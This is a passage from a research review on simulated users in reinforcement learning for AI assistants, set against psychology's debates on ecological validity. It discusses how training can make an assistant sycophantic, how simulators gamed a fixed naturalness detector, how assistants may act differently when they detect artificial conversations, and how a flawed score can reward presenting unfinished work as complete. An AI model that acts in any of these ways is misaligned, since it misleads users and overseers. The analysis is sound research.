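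These errors are probably too high, because each task's level depends on just five simulated conversations. When all five failed, that was partly bad luck, and the task would probably succeed more often if the same simulator tried again. But this affects every group, so it can't easily explain why the error was so much larger for some of them.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers blamed the user alone for 62.2% of 45 failed conversations with people, compared with 40.0% of 45 failed conversations with simulated users. People misunderstood the task or complied with only part of it. An assistant that trains on simulated users gets less practice noticing such misunderstandings and helping to resolve them.

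Training a simulator on real messages helps it imitate only the kinds of users who wrote some of them. Mehri and colleagues suspect that WildChat has too many programmers, because people reached it through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compiled profiles of 7,275 WildChat users. Its pool of people aged 55 and over contained 38 profiles, compared with 1,385 for those under 25. A language model guessed many of the ages, and only 30 of the 54 guesses checked were right, but the imbalance is too large for these errors to matter much. A simulator trained on this data learns from very few examples of the age group in which *Lost in Simulation* found the widest difference between dialects.

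### Why a stronger model is not reliably a better simulator

Better language models do not always narrow the gap between simulated and real users. In Mehri and colleagues' results, larger models did better in the Gemma and gpt-oss families, but the small Llama model beat one nearly nine times its size. Capability helps to some extent, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro led the role-playing simulators. But Naous and colleagues, who built UserLM, conclude that better assistants make worse simulators.

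To test their view that an assistant's orderly habits are to blame, they trained UserLM from two starting points. One was a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the other had also been trained as an assistant. The version that started from the base model predicted real users' messages better. Mehri and colleagues found the same tendency in models that had not been trained on users' messages. On writing, the base version of Qwen3.5 4B had a lower divergence (0.557) than the assistant version (0.609).

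*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues on such grounds that much current work fixes faults that a base model wouldn't have. This seems too strong, since a gap of 0.557 is still very large. Training as an assistant accounts for some of the lost variety but evidently not most of it.

A second obstacle is that a simulator has to produce unlikely replies as well as likely ones. Wu and Khatua describe in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* how HumanLM's developers spent a month trying to train it on text from other language models. The developers asked models to comment on a Reddit post about whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives. At first the models hedged. With a better prompt they took sides, but for much the same reasons every time. Real commenters mocked the post, analysed how Reddit had become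 political, or objected that ignoring politics is a privilege.

The team then ran RL twice, once on about 10,000 synthetic replies and once on about 10,000 real ones. The reward measured how similar the model's comment was to the reply in the data. It rose steadily on synthetic replies and hardly moved on real ones. To find out why, the team measured how predictable each kind of reply was to another model, Qwen3 8B. Text from GPT-4o-mini was about as predictable as Qwen's own, while human replies were less predictable and varied much more. Wu and Khatua conclude that training on synthetic replies teaches a model to stay within a range that all language models share.

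The flat reward on real replies is weaker evidence than it appears. If a hundred people would answer a post in a hundred different ways, even a perfect simulator would seldom match the one reply in the data. But the result on synthetic replies is a useful warning. A developer who had only synthetic replies would have seen the reward rise and believed that the simulator was becoming more human.

### Learning from real users, and its limits

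Training simulators on real messages restores some variety. Naous and colleagues measured how little vocabulary overlapped among 2,000 opening messages from each source. UserLM, a small model by current standards with 8 billion parameters, scored 94.6%, almost the same as real users at 94.0%, while GPT-4o scored 74.4%. Mehri and colleagues also found that UserLM was the least like the other simulators they compared.

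Zhu and colleagues gave a general-purpose model instructions for imitating particular people. GPT-4o wrote up to 15 instructions for each WildChat user, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation, with examples from that person's messages. The simulator then pursued the goal of one of that person's conversations, and a judge compared the result with the original. To make the test fair, the researchers removed examples from the conversation being tested.

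The judge found a match in 45.3% of comparisons when the simulator had a profile of the user and 24.2% when it didn't. Both averages include technical knowledge, which matched 93% of the time either way. On the other four dimensions, which cover personality, writing style, sharing of information and pacing, profiles raised the average from about 7% to 33%, but two thirds of comparisons still failed. For example, one medical student had pasted in exam questions, each starting with a full stop. Without the profile, the simulator opened with "Hi there!" and explained what it was looking for, while with the profile it wrote an exam question that started with a full stop.

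Short character descriptions are much less effective. When the prompt described the character as extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." Zhu and colleagues call exaggeration like Llama's directive amplification. Including the emotional instructions in τ-bench's tasks made GPT-5-mini's messages more than twice as long and words of frustration eight times as common. A developer who adds an angry persona to the training loop may therefore get either a caricature or almost no anger, depending on the model.

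Personas that fit the task have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues gave some simulators a specific identity, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. These simulators talked more about who they were supposed to be, and for GPT-5.2 the distance from real users in personal disclosure rose from 58% to 92%. The other two models showed the same pattern. The personas made almost no difference to how closely the simulators' feedback to the assistant matched that of real users.

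The method in *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) bases the differences between simulated users on real conversations. It extracts attributes of behaviour from 600 real coding conversations, then samples a new combination of them for each simulated user. By Mehri and colleagues' measure, this brought every simulator tested much closer to real users. With personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented characters, the simulators' behaviour remained nearly uniform.

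Another way to add variety is to choose one of several simulators at random for each conversation. Mathematically, a mixture cannot diverge from real users more than its members do on average, but it can be worse than the better member. Mehri and colleagues found that combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence on coding from 0.246 to 0.226, and combining either with UserLM reduced it to 0.401 on writing. But Gemma 4 31B did worse on coding when combined with Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.346) than alone (0.297). Mixing works best when each simulator covers users the others miss, but even the best mixtures remain far from the real population.

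### Sounding natural and staying on task

A trained simulator sounds more like a person but often strays from its assigned goal. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, measured both qualities in conversations based on 2,000 goals from WildChat. They split each goal into one to seven pieces of information that the simulator should convey, and defined coverage as the share it did convey.

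Three detectors tested naturalness; each estimated whether a person wrote the messages. A conversation passes if at least one detector classifies its messages as human-written. It counts as valid if it also covers at least 80% of the goal, ends properly and avoids basic faults such as copying out the goal or taking on the assistant's role.

| User | Coverage | Passes as natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
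| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| HumanLM | 58.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| UserLM | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| Suh and colleagues' simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% |

HumanLM matched the best general-purpose models in Mehri and colleagues' comparison on coding, yet almost none of its conversations were valid in this test. The tests differ in several ways, and HumanLM's developers did not train it to pursue goals like these. Even so, a simulator can have a realistic mix of behaviours overall while few of its conversations could replace a real one.

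A simulator that drifts off task can also seem more demanding than it is. In Naous and colleagues' study, a GPT-4o assistant solved 74.6% of coding and mathematics tasks when GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. They treat the lower figure as more realistic. But if UserLM left out as much of these tasks as it did of the goals in Gul and colleagues' study, the assistant may have failed some because it never received the information it needed. In training, such failures would penalize the assistant for the simulator's omissions.

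Zhu and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used their profiles in τ-bench. The agent's success rate fell by just over three points on average, which they attributed to realistic friction. In one case, a terse customer asked to cancel the reservations "as listed" and the agent cancelled four instead of two, as might well happen with a real customer. In another, the simulator was supposed to insist on a refund five times, but its hesitant profile led it to agree to a cancellation at the first offer. That failure is weak evidence about the agent, because the simulator had abandoned its goal.

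Gul and colleagues' own simulator, UserLM-2.0, reduces the trade-off. They first trained it on WildChat users' messages, then used RL to reward both coverage and naturalness. The reward for naturalness came from a small detector that they retrained every 25 steps. When they left the detector unchanged, the simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths and numbers of messages that reliably fooled the detector. Only 11.3% of its conversations then passed the final test, compared with 42.0% when there was no reward for naturalness.

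UserLM-2.0 still doesn't closely match real users. A detector trained specifically to recognise it gave its conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real, compared with 96.4% for people's. It also performs poorly on complicated requests. When the goal had seven parts, only 12.6% of its conversations were valid, although the figure for every simulator released earlier was below 1%. About a fifth of real conversations also fail the validity test, so a developer who trained only on valid conversations would filter out some things that real users do.

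How good a simulator appears depends heavily on the test. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested evaluation methods by deliberately damaging a simulator in ten ways, such as changing its goal, swapping its writing style or telling it to approve broken work. Evaluation methods from four earlier studies each detected at most six of the ten changes, and the one adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* detected none. The researchers' own method detected all ten, which is less surprising because they designed it with such failures in mind.

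They then used it on six simulators and 351 real sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games with an AI agent. No simulator was best at all three things they measured: ranking agents correctly, matching users as a population and staying faithful to the individual user. Some of the older methods gave higher overall scores to simulators that accepted broken work. A developer who relied on such a score could choose a simulator that rewards an assistant for presenting unfinished work as complete.

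## What does psychology say about generalising from artificial situations?

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about when behaviour in an artificial situation shows how people behave elsewhere. Their term for the issue, ecological validity, has two meanings, and both are useful for thinking about simulated users. The research is about people, so it applies to the values of AI assistants only by analogy.

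### A cue and the fact it indicates

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" for the correlation, in a particular environment, between a cue and the fact it indicates. People often use cues to judge things they can't observe directly. *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives the example of a shopper judging a banana's ripeness from its colour. A cue is a perfect guide if the correlation is 1 and useless if it is 0.

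A cue that is a good guide in one environment can be a poor one in another. *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) describes a study in which a recorder stopped a student at random points in her day, asked her how big the thing she was looking at was, and then measured it. In 93 of the 174 situations, the object's real size was compared with the size of its image on the retina, and the two correlated at 0.70. Among the 59 objects larger than 10 centimetres, the correlation was only 0.14. Very small objects always make small images, because the eye can't focus on them from close enough to make the image large, so leaving them out removed most of the correlation.

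Her estimates of real size nevertheless correlated at about 0.99 with the measurements, so she must have used other cues, such as cues to distance. Brunswik reports preliminary figures for three of these, which his student Stanford Seidner took from magazine photographs. An object's distance correlated at about 0.6 with its height in the picture, 0.4 with the number of things in between, and 0.2 with brightness. No single cue is reliable, but a perceiver who weights each one roughly by its reliability can still make very accurate estimates.

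### Pushback as a cue

A user's objection is also a cue that the assistant may have made a mistake. How much weight it deserves depends on who is objecting. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose an assistant answers questions like the one about 1900 and is wrong half the time. In training it talks to scripted users, who push back on 90% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Real users are less well informed, and push back on 50% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. Let a be the rate of pushback on wrong answers, b the rate on right answers, and p the average of the two. When half of the answers are wrong, the correlation between pushback and error is

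correlation = (a − b) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

This is 0.8 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.80 for the scripted users and 0.2 / (2 × 0.49), or about 0.20, for the real users. In Brunswik's terms, pushback is a better cue in training than any of Seidner's cues to distance, but after release it is about as weak as brightness.

| Out of 1,000 answers, half of them wrong | Scripted users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Pushback on wrong answers | 450 | 250 |
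| Pushback on right answers | 50 | 150 |
| Share of pushback aimed at a right answer | 10% | 37.5% |

An assistant that learned in training to yield to every objection would drop a correct answer in 10% of these cases. With real users, it would do so in 37.5% of them. It would look sycophantic to anyone who studied it after release, although yielding had worked well in training.

Yielding to these real users would still be right more often than not, but only because the assistant is wrong so often. If it improved until just 10% of its answers were wrong, then out of 1,000 answers, real users would object to 50 wrong ones and 270 right ones, so 84% of their pushback would be mistaken. Even the scripted users would be mistaken half the time, objecting to 90 wrong answers and 90 right ones. How often pushback is right therefore depends on the assistant as well as the user, and a habit of yielding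 learned early in training, when mistakes are common, may be a bad one by the end. Further training can correct it, provided the judge detects when the assistant abandons a correct answer.

Huang's comparison of real users with the simulator Luna provides measured pushback rates for a similar calculation, which covers conversations where the assistant had disagreed with the user. If half of the assistant's answers had been wrong, the correlation between pushback and error would have been 0.29 for Luna and 0.05 for real users. About 30% of Luna's objections would have been to correct answers, compared with 45% of real users' objections. The difference between Luna and real users is smaller than in the constructed example but in the same direction.

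An assistant can check a user's objection for itself. For example, it can apply the rule for century years to determine whether 1900 was a leap year. But if users are right nine times out of ten when they object, the assistant gains little from checking. Training with them could teach it to rely on objections instead of checking, even though checking is more reliable.

### Sampling situations as well as people

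Brunswik's remedy for unrepresentative experiments was representative design. Researchers who want to generalise to a population of people draw a sample from it, and Brunswik argued that they should sample situations in the same way. Kenneth Hammond, a prominent follower of Brunswik, writes in *Representative Design* (1998) that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they sampled. Hammond accuses psychologists of a double standard, because they check carefully how a study chose its participants but hardly ask how it chose what the participants saw.

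Hammond (1978) gives examples in an earlier paper, *Psychology's Scientific Revolution*. In a 1977 experiment, 118 people all rated the same person, so the sample of raters was large but only one person was being rated. He also cites a review of 63 studies of whether an experimenter's sex affects the results. Only eight of them used at least ten experimenters of each sex. If a study uses only one man and one woman, any difference might be due to something else about them.

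The same objection applies to an assistant trained in 100,000 conversations with one role-playing simulator, because a large number of conversations does not guarantee a wide range of users. If the simulator always apologises when the assistant makes a mistake, more conversations with it will not show the assistant how other users might react.

Representative design also requires that features occur together as they do outside the laboratory. Experimenters usually vary factors independently to separate their effects, which removes the natural correlations between them. Developers who write personas can make the same mistake. Suppose that experts tend to write short objections that are usually correct, while beginners write long ones that are often wrong. A developer who picks expertise and message length separately for each simulated user may get the right number of experts and the right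 number of short messages, but the length of an objection will no longer indicate whether it is likely to be correct.

Sampling situations takes a lot of work. Brunswik admits that his survey of one student took an almost inordinate amount of working time. Hammond expected recordings and computer displays to remove this obstacle. Conversation logs have largely removed it for chat, because a developer can draw thousands of situations from them at random. The developer must still decide which population to sample, since a random sample of WildChat represents the people who used WildChat.

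A strictly representative sample may also be a poor choice for training, because it would contain few people in distress and a developer might reasonably want many more. Oversampling them is compatible with Brunswik's reasoning if the developer knows the real proportions and keeps the cues in those conversations realistic. An assistant trained on many distressed users who all announce their distress in the first sentence would still be unprepared for those who hide it.

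Researchers have extended the principle from experiments to learning, which is closer to what happens in RL. Pinder et al. apply it to how athletes practise in *Representative Learning Design and Functionality of Research and Practice in Sport*. A cricketer who practises against a bowling machine doesn't see a bowler's run-up or arm, so he can't learn to read them, however many balls he hits.

### How the term acquired a second meaning

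Most psychologists now use "ecological validity" differently, to mean how far findings hold outside the laboratory. The change goes back at least to Martin Orne, a hypnosis researcher at Harvard. In a footnote to *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) defined the term as "appropriate generalization from the laboratory to nonexperimental situations" and attributed this meaning to Brunswik. John Kihlstrom, a psychologist and former student of Orne's, looked for the phrase in the work Orne cited. He reports in the newsletter of the Brunswik Society (2022) that it isn't there, and that the nearest passage is about sampling situations.

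Hammond complained in 1978 that the new usage was making the term "ecological validity" meaningless. Some authors applied it to experiments, others to results or theories. The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner wrote that it had no accepted definition and proposed two. Hammond dates the confusion to 1974, but Orne's footnote shows that it began at least twelve years earlier. Hammond's main objection doesn't depend on the date. Representative design requires researchers to list the conditions a result is supposed to cover and show how the experiment sampled them, but they can call an experiment ecologically valid without doing either. In 1998, Hammond found it ironic that psychologists who ignored representative design were asking for much the same thing under the wrong name.

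The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is less critical, noting that ideas naturally evolve. That is a fair answer to a complaint about vocabulary, but the looser meaning still isn't clear. Pinson (2025) found that papers published by the engineering association IEEE use the term in place of several others, including external validity and superficial realism.

In *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"*, Kihlstrom (2021) tries to reconcile the two meanings by arguing that both are legitimate, because the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment. He relies on Orne's other idea, demand characteristics, which are all the cues that reveal to a participant what an experiment is about and what the experimenter hopes to find.

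Orne had noticed how much people will do once they have agreed to take part in an experiment. When he asked acquaintances to do him a favour and then requested five push-ups, they asked why, whereas people who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment asked where they should do them. In another trial, participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and were told to keep working. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Orne then had participants tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still went on for hours. Afterwards, they said they had taken the task for a test of endurance or something similar. These informal trials had only three or four people per group, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how large it is.

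According to Orne, participants try to work out the purpose of a study and behave as a good subject would, mostly without being aware of it. If the purpose is too obvious, they may act against what the study seems to predict, in order to be honest. Kihlstrom argues in the Brunswik Society newsletter that the cues participants use to infer the purpose are informative in the laboratory but have no counterpart outside it. To the extent that participants act on these cues, their behaviour won't generalise. On this view, strange materials don't necessarily make an experiment invalid, and a lifelike experiment can still fail if something in it reveals its purpose.

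The reconciliation works for cues that exist only in the laboratory, but it doesn't address the problem in the constructed example. Users push back both in training and after release, so pushback doesn't show that a conversation is part of training, though it means something different in each setting. Simulated users can therefore mislead an assistant in two ways. Brunswik's work suggests that they can change the meaning of a cue that real users also give, and Orne's suggests that they can supply a cue that real users never give. An opening message that includes every order number and postcode could be a cue of the second kind, if an assistant learned to behave differently whenever it saw one.

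Recruited participants raise Orne's problem in another form. Someone paid to play a customer knows they are in a study and may persist for the researcher's sake. This fits the patience that Ai and colleagues saw in people who phoned the Pittsburgh bus line from a laboratory. Corneille and Lush (2023), in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, warn that experimental reports now rarely consider such effects.

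### What "the real world" leaves out

Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, argue that researchers shouldn't ask whether an experiment resembles the "real world", because the phrase doesn't specify anything. They describe a dispute from the 1890s. Edward Thorndike studied how cats learn by shutting them in boxes that opened when they pushed a latch. Wesley Mills objected that a cat in a box can't act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without identifying anything concrete that made them unfit.

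Holleman and colleagues take their modern example from a study of where people look while baking a cake together. The participants rarely looked at each other, and the researchers said they could not generalise about how much people look at their partner in "any given real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues reply that there is no such category of behaviour. People baking a cake, sharing a meal and sitting in a waiting room look at one another for different reasons, so researchers should specify which situations they are studying and find out what those situations have in common.

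They are equally sceptical of ranking experiments from simple to complex. Vision researchers regard a blurry striped patch as simple because they can describe it mathematically, and a photograph of zebras as complex, though a participant may find the zebras much easier to recognise. Whether a stimulus counts as simple depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

This advice applies to research on simulated users, where "real-world" can refer to paid workers on an assigned task. Saying that training should use realistic conversations repeats Mills's complaint. It would be more useful to specify whether the user needs the answer, believes the claim he is defending, and can leave, and how often he objects when the assistant is right. Each of these could change what an assistant learns about candour, and a developer can check each one separately. But nobody knows in advance which features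 matter, so a developer who matches every feature on a list may still miss an important one.

### Whether realism is necessary

Psychologists who study memory have had the fiercest dispute about realism. Ulric Neisser opened a 1978 conference by attacking a century of laboratory research. According to *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research* (Kvavilashvili and Ellis, 2004), he said the research had discovered little that a child didn't know and ignored questions people care about, such as why they forget appointments. He also said that results from lists of unrelated words were unlikely to apply to everyday life.

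Banaji and Crowder (1989) replied to Neisser in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*. They imagined a movement for "everyday chemistry" whose members gave up test tubes to watch dough rise in bakeries. They thought Neisser had confused lifelike methods with general conclusions. A study can have either without the other, they argued, and researchers who must choose should prefer an artificial method that yields a general result.

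One of Banaji and Crowder's examples is research on whether people remember pleasant events better than unpleasant ones. Early studies that asked about real memories, such as those of a Christmas holiday, typically found that they do. Laboratory studies with prepared material found that people remember both pleasant and unpleasant material better than neutral material. Banaji and Crowder suspect that the real memories misled researchers, because people go over their pleasant memories more often, and this rehearsal may explain the advantage. Real conversations can mislead in the same way. If users who get flattering replies also tend to bring easier questions, flattery will look more helpful in the logs than it is.

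Some findings from very artificial experiments also hold in everyday settings. Kvavilashvili and Ellis describe an experiment from 1897 in which people learned nonsense syllables through 24 repetitions. Those who spread the repetitions over twelve days recalled three times as much as those who did them all in three days. Later researchers found the same advantage for spelling lists and lectures in classrooms, and for postal workers learning to type postcodes. But Kvavilashvili and Ellis say such examples are few, partly because memory researchers seldom tried to repeat their findings outside the laboratory. They also conclude that the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Neisser had never called for an end to laboratory work, and by 1988 he was praising some of it.

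Douglas Mook made a different case for artificial experiments in his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*. He argued that many experiments aren't meant to predict everyday behaviour. Harry Harlow's experiment with infant monkeys, for example, only had to show what can happen. He gave the infants two artificial mothers, a wire one that supplied milk and a cloth one, and they spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. Monkeys don't face this choice in the wild, but the result still counted against the theory that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers provide food.

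Mook's defence applies to an experiment that tests whether training with agreeable users can make an assistant sycophantic. Researchers can choose any users for such an experiment, because one clear case proves that it can happen. The defence doesn't apply to training an assistant that people will use, because the developer is relying on behaviour learned in the artificial situation to carry over to real conversations.

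An experiment need not look like everyday life, even when the aim is to generalise. In a 1968 handbook chapter, the social psychologists Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith distinguished mundane realism, or resemblance to everyday events, from experimental realism, which means that participants take the situation seriously and feel its force. Solomon Asch's conformity experiments have little mundane realism. A participant compared the lengths of lines after several other people, all secretly working for Asch, had given the same wrong answer. People rarely judge lines in a group, but the participants felt real pressure to go along, and many did.

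For simulated users, typing errors and lower-case letters are examples of mundane realism. Experimental realism has no exact equivalent, because nobody knows whether a language model can feel involved in anything. The nearest equivalent is a conversation that forces the assistant to choose between conflicting aims. A simulator that types like a teenager but accepts every correction never makes the assistant choose between candour and pleasing the user, whereas one that writes stiff, formal prose could force that choice by insisting on a false claim. Measures of how human a simulator's messages look, such as the detectors that Gul and colleagues used, are therefore weak evidence of whether it tests an assistant's values.

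### How often laboratory results hold elsewhere

The dispute about realism is partly a question of fact, and psychologists have tried to answer it by comparing laboratory results with field results. In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory* (1999), Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman collected 38 pairs of average effects from earlier reviews. Each pair contained the laboratory effect and the corresponding field effect for one topic, such as aggression or leadership. The two correlated at 0.73, meaning that topics with large effects in the laboratory tended to have large ones in the field. The researchers concluded that laboratory research was sounder than its critics believed.

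Even when this correlation is high, many individual laboratory findings can fail to hold in the field. The correlation would also be the same if every effect were half as large in the field. And the comparison could include only topics that enough people had studied in both the laboratory and the field, which may be the topics where a laboratory version makes sense.

Gregory Mitchell repeated the exercise in 2012 with 217 comparisons, in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*. Agreement varied widely between branches of psychology. In industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, laboratory and field effects correlated at 0.89. In social psychology the correlation was 0.53, and about a quarter of the effects changed direction, so something that increased a behaviour in one setting reduced it in the other. Large laboratory effects held up more reliably in the field than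 small and medium ones.

Mitchell's results make it hard to generalise about artificial situations. An effect may persist outside the laboratory because it doesn't depend on the details of the setting, as the advantage of spaced practice evidently doesn't. Social behaviour seems to depend on them more. Candour and flattery are social behaviours, so this is a reason for caution about simulated users, but the connection is loose. Neither study included language models, and we can't use a correlation across topics in human psychology to estimate the probability that an assistant's tendency will persist after release.

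### When people play a part

Studies of role-play come closer to the case of simulated users, because one side of the conversation is pretending. Police forces train officers to interview suspects by having them practise on actors. In *The (In)Authenticity of Simulated Talk* (2013), Elizabeth Stokoe compared such sessions with recordings of actual police interviews. She used conversation analysis, which examines in fine detail how each turn of talk responds to the one before.

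The officers did many of the same things in both settings, in much the same order, but in the role-plays they did them more elaborately and explicitly, and sometimes exaggerated them. Stokoe attributes this to trainees making their skills visible to their assessors. In a real interview, the officer has a case to pursue and the suspect may be facing a criminal charge. Assessors of role-plays may therefore reward displays of skill that aren't part of good interviewing.

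Stokoe's study is a closer parallel to RL than most laboratory research, because the judge in the training loop is also an assessor reading a transcript. An assistant could score higher by announcing that it has carefully considered the user's objection than by briefly giving the right answer. The study shows that talk in simulated interviews differs from talk in real ones, but it doesn't measure whether officers who trained with actors later conducted worse interviews.

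Medical schools often use simulated patients, people trained to present a particular complaint. Jan-Joost Rethans and colleagues used them to study 36 Dutch family doctors in *Does Competence of General Practitioners Predict Their Performance?* (1991). The doctors saw simulated patients in an examination, where they knew the patients were simulated, and in their own surgeries, where the patients came unannounced and posed as ordinary ones. The doctors scored higher in the examination, and their examination scores alone hardly predicted how they did in their surgeries. A relationship appeared only when the researchers accounted for how long the consultations lasted and how efficiently the doctors used the time.

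The patients were simulated in both settings, so poor acting can't explain the difference. But in one setting the doctors knew they were being examined and were free of the pressures of an ordinary working day. Even a perfectly lifelike simulated user wouldn't solve this problem if an assistant could tell from something else that the conversation was artificial, as some models apparently can. The study is also somewhat reassuring about simulation, because actors with a script could pass as patients on unannounced visits to a real surgery and reveal how doctors behave there.

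### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

Brunswik's reasoning applies to language models with little change, because it concerns the statistics of an environment and makes few assumptions about the learner. If yielding to pushback earned reward in training because the pushback was nearly always justified, the assistant may learn to yield, and its training contains no evidence that other users' pushback will be justified less often. The point about sampling also applies to language models.

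Orne's ideas need more adjustment. His participants wanted to contribute to science and worried about spoiling the experiment, but an assistant can respond to the signs of an artificial conversation without any such motive. If a behaviour earns more reward when those signs are present, training can link the behaviour directly to the signs. Training can also be flawed when the signs are absent. In the constructed example, the scripted users mislead the assistant without revealing that the conversation is artificial.

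A more basic difference is that most psychological experiments try to observe behaviour that people already have, whereas training changes the learner. If adding up digits for five hours is an unrepresentative task, it can mislead the experimenter, but the participant goes home with the same character she arrived with. Unrepresentative training situations give the developer a misleading picture of the assistant and also change the assistant itself. Research on athletes, police officers and doctors is therefore a better guide than research on memory, but those people practise for hours or days and then spend years being corrected by real opponents, suspects and patients. An assistant may get most of its practice in conversation from simulated users and then be released to millions of people at once.

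However, before RL begins, an assistant has already been trained on an enormous number of arguments between people, including many in which the person who objected was wrong. This may make it less dependent on its simulated users than a learner with no other experience would be. How much less is an empirical question that research on human beings can't answer.

Language models are also much easier to experiment on than people. Brunswik could follow one student through her day, but no psychologist can raise the same person twice in different surroundings. A developer can train two copies of one model with different users, keep everything else the same, and put both copies through identical conversations. With enough computing time, developers can directly run the kind of comparison that psychologists had to piece together from dozens of separate reviews.

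## How can the choice of users change what values training produces?

In RL, each user message creates the situation the assistant responds to next, and in some set-ups the user's rating is also the reward. Replacing real users with simulated ones can therefore change what the assistant practises, which behaviour earns reward, or both. The evidence that this changes an assistant's values is indirect. It consists of arithmetic, theorems, and experiments on game-playing agents and language models, none of which compared the values of assistants trained with simulated users to those of assistants trained with real users.

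Suh and colleagues describe the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that turns one state of the conversation into the next. RL adjusts the assistant to raise its expected reward:

J = Σ P(T) · R(T)

P(T) is again the probability of a conversation T, and R(T) is its reward. The choice of user always affects P(T), and it also affects R(T) if the user rates the assistant.

The choice of users could change the values that training produces in three ways. First, situations that bring out a value may be rare or absent in training. Second, the same behaviour may earn a different reward depending on the user. Third, simulated users may have recognisable habits, so that an assistant learns to behave differently with them than with everyone else.

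### Rare situations

Consider two assistants that both know 1900 was not a leap year. One holds to its correct answer when a user pushes back, and the other yields. Until somebody pushes back, they behave identically and earn the same reward. Suppose that after pushback, a judge that checks the facts gives 0.9 for holding and 0.2 for yielding, while the users themselves, who dislike corrections, give 0.3 and 0.9. Averaged over all conversations,

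advantage of holding = share of conversations with pushback × (reward for holding − reward for yielding)

| Source of the reward | Simulated users, pushback in 1% of conversations | Real users, pushback in 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that checks the facts | 0.007 | 0.105 |
| User's own rating | −0.006 | −0.09 |

These numbers are invented, although 15% is close to the share of follow-up messages in WildChat that criticise the assistant. A simulator like Luna, which pushed back more often than real users, would reverse the comparison. The example covers only cases where the assistant is right. When some objections are justified, how reliably pushback signals a mistake also matters.

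Real users make the advantage fifteen times larger in both rows, but they don't change its sign. They push the assistant harder towards candour when the reward comes from the judge, and harder towards sycophancy when it comes from user ratings.

It is not obvious that frequency should matter at all. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a common form of training that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each conversation x, the ideal solution gives a reply y the probability

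π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

Here π_base is the starting model's probability, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the optimisation. If the assistant starts out equally likely to hold or yield and β is 5, it ends up holding 97% of the time under the judge's rewards and 5% of the time under the user ratings. These figures are the same whether pushback occurs in 1% of conversations or in 15%, because the formula doesn't include how common x is.

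Training stops before reaching this ideal, and the model has to use the same parameters in every conversation. If users rarely push back, most of the variation in reward comes from other things, such as how clearly the assistant wrote.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that training can end with the wrong goal if it stops short of the best possible score. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a wrong goal leads to worse behaviour than the right one only in a share α of the training situations. Pursuing the wrong goal then lowers the average score by at most α, so training that ends anywhere within ε of the best possible score can end with the wrong goal whenever α is no larger than ε. Under the fact-checking judge, an assistant that always yields scores 0.007 below the best possible with the simulated users and 0.105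 below it with the real ones. If training ends within 0.01 of the best score, only the real users rule this assistant out. The theorem shows that training can end with the wrong goal, but not how likely this is.

One remedy is to seek out situations where the agent has the most regret, meaning the largest shortfall from the best achievable reward. The yielding assistant has a regret of 0.7 after pushback and none elsewhere, so this method would keep supplying pushback until the assistant stopped yielding. In experiments with simple mazes, such methods prevented the wrong goal more reliably than random sampling did, though not always. A simulator suits this approach because a developer can make it push back as often as needed. But the method assumes that the reward is right in those situations. If the reward came from the user ratings in the table, the method would train assistants that hold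 firm to give way.

How much training changes an assistant also depends on how it already behaves. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a behaviour is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its initial probability, so a behaviour the assistant almost always shows changes little. The same is true of the training loop with five parallel conversations. If an assistant yields to only 1% of pushback, then even when the user pushes back in all five conversations, the assistant keeps its position in all of them 95% of the time. The update then has no yielding reply to compare with the others.

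### A different reward

Under light optimisation, a model agrees with users' false beliefs more often if the starting model's agreeing replies have a higher average reward than its correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this difference to the people who compare replies to produce training data. If these people favour agreement strongly enough, a reward model trained on their choices gives agreeing replies higher rewards. In the researchers' experiments, such differences in reward were common and predicted the direction in which the behaviour changed.

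Strong optimisation can reverse the direction, because it favours the highest-scoring replies. Suppose holding always scores 0.7, while yielding scores 0.5 nine times out of ten and 1.0 the tenth time, when the apology is especially charming. Yielding then averages only 0.55. By the formula above, yielding becomes less common when β is 1, but its odds roughly double when β is 10. A developer who had checked only that the judge scored candour higher on average would not expect this.

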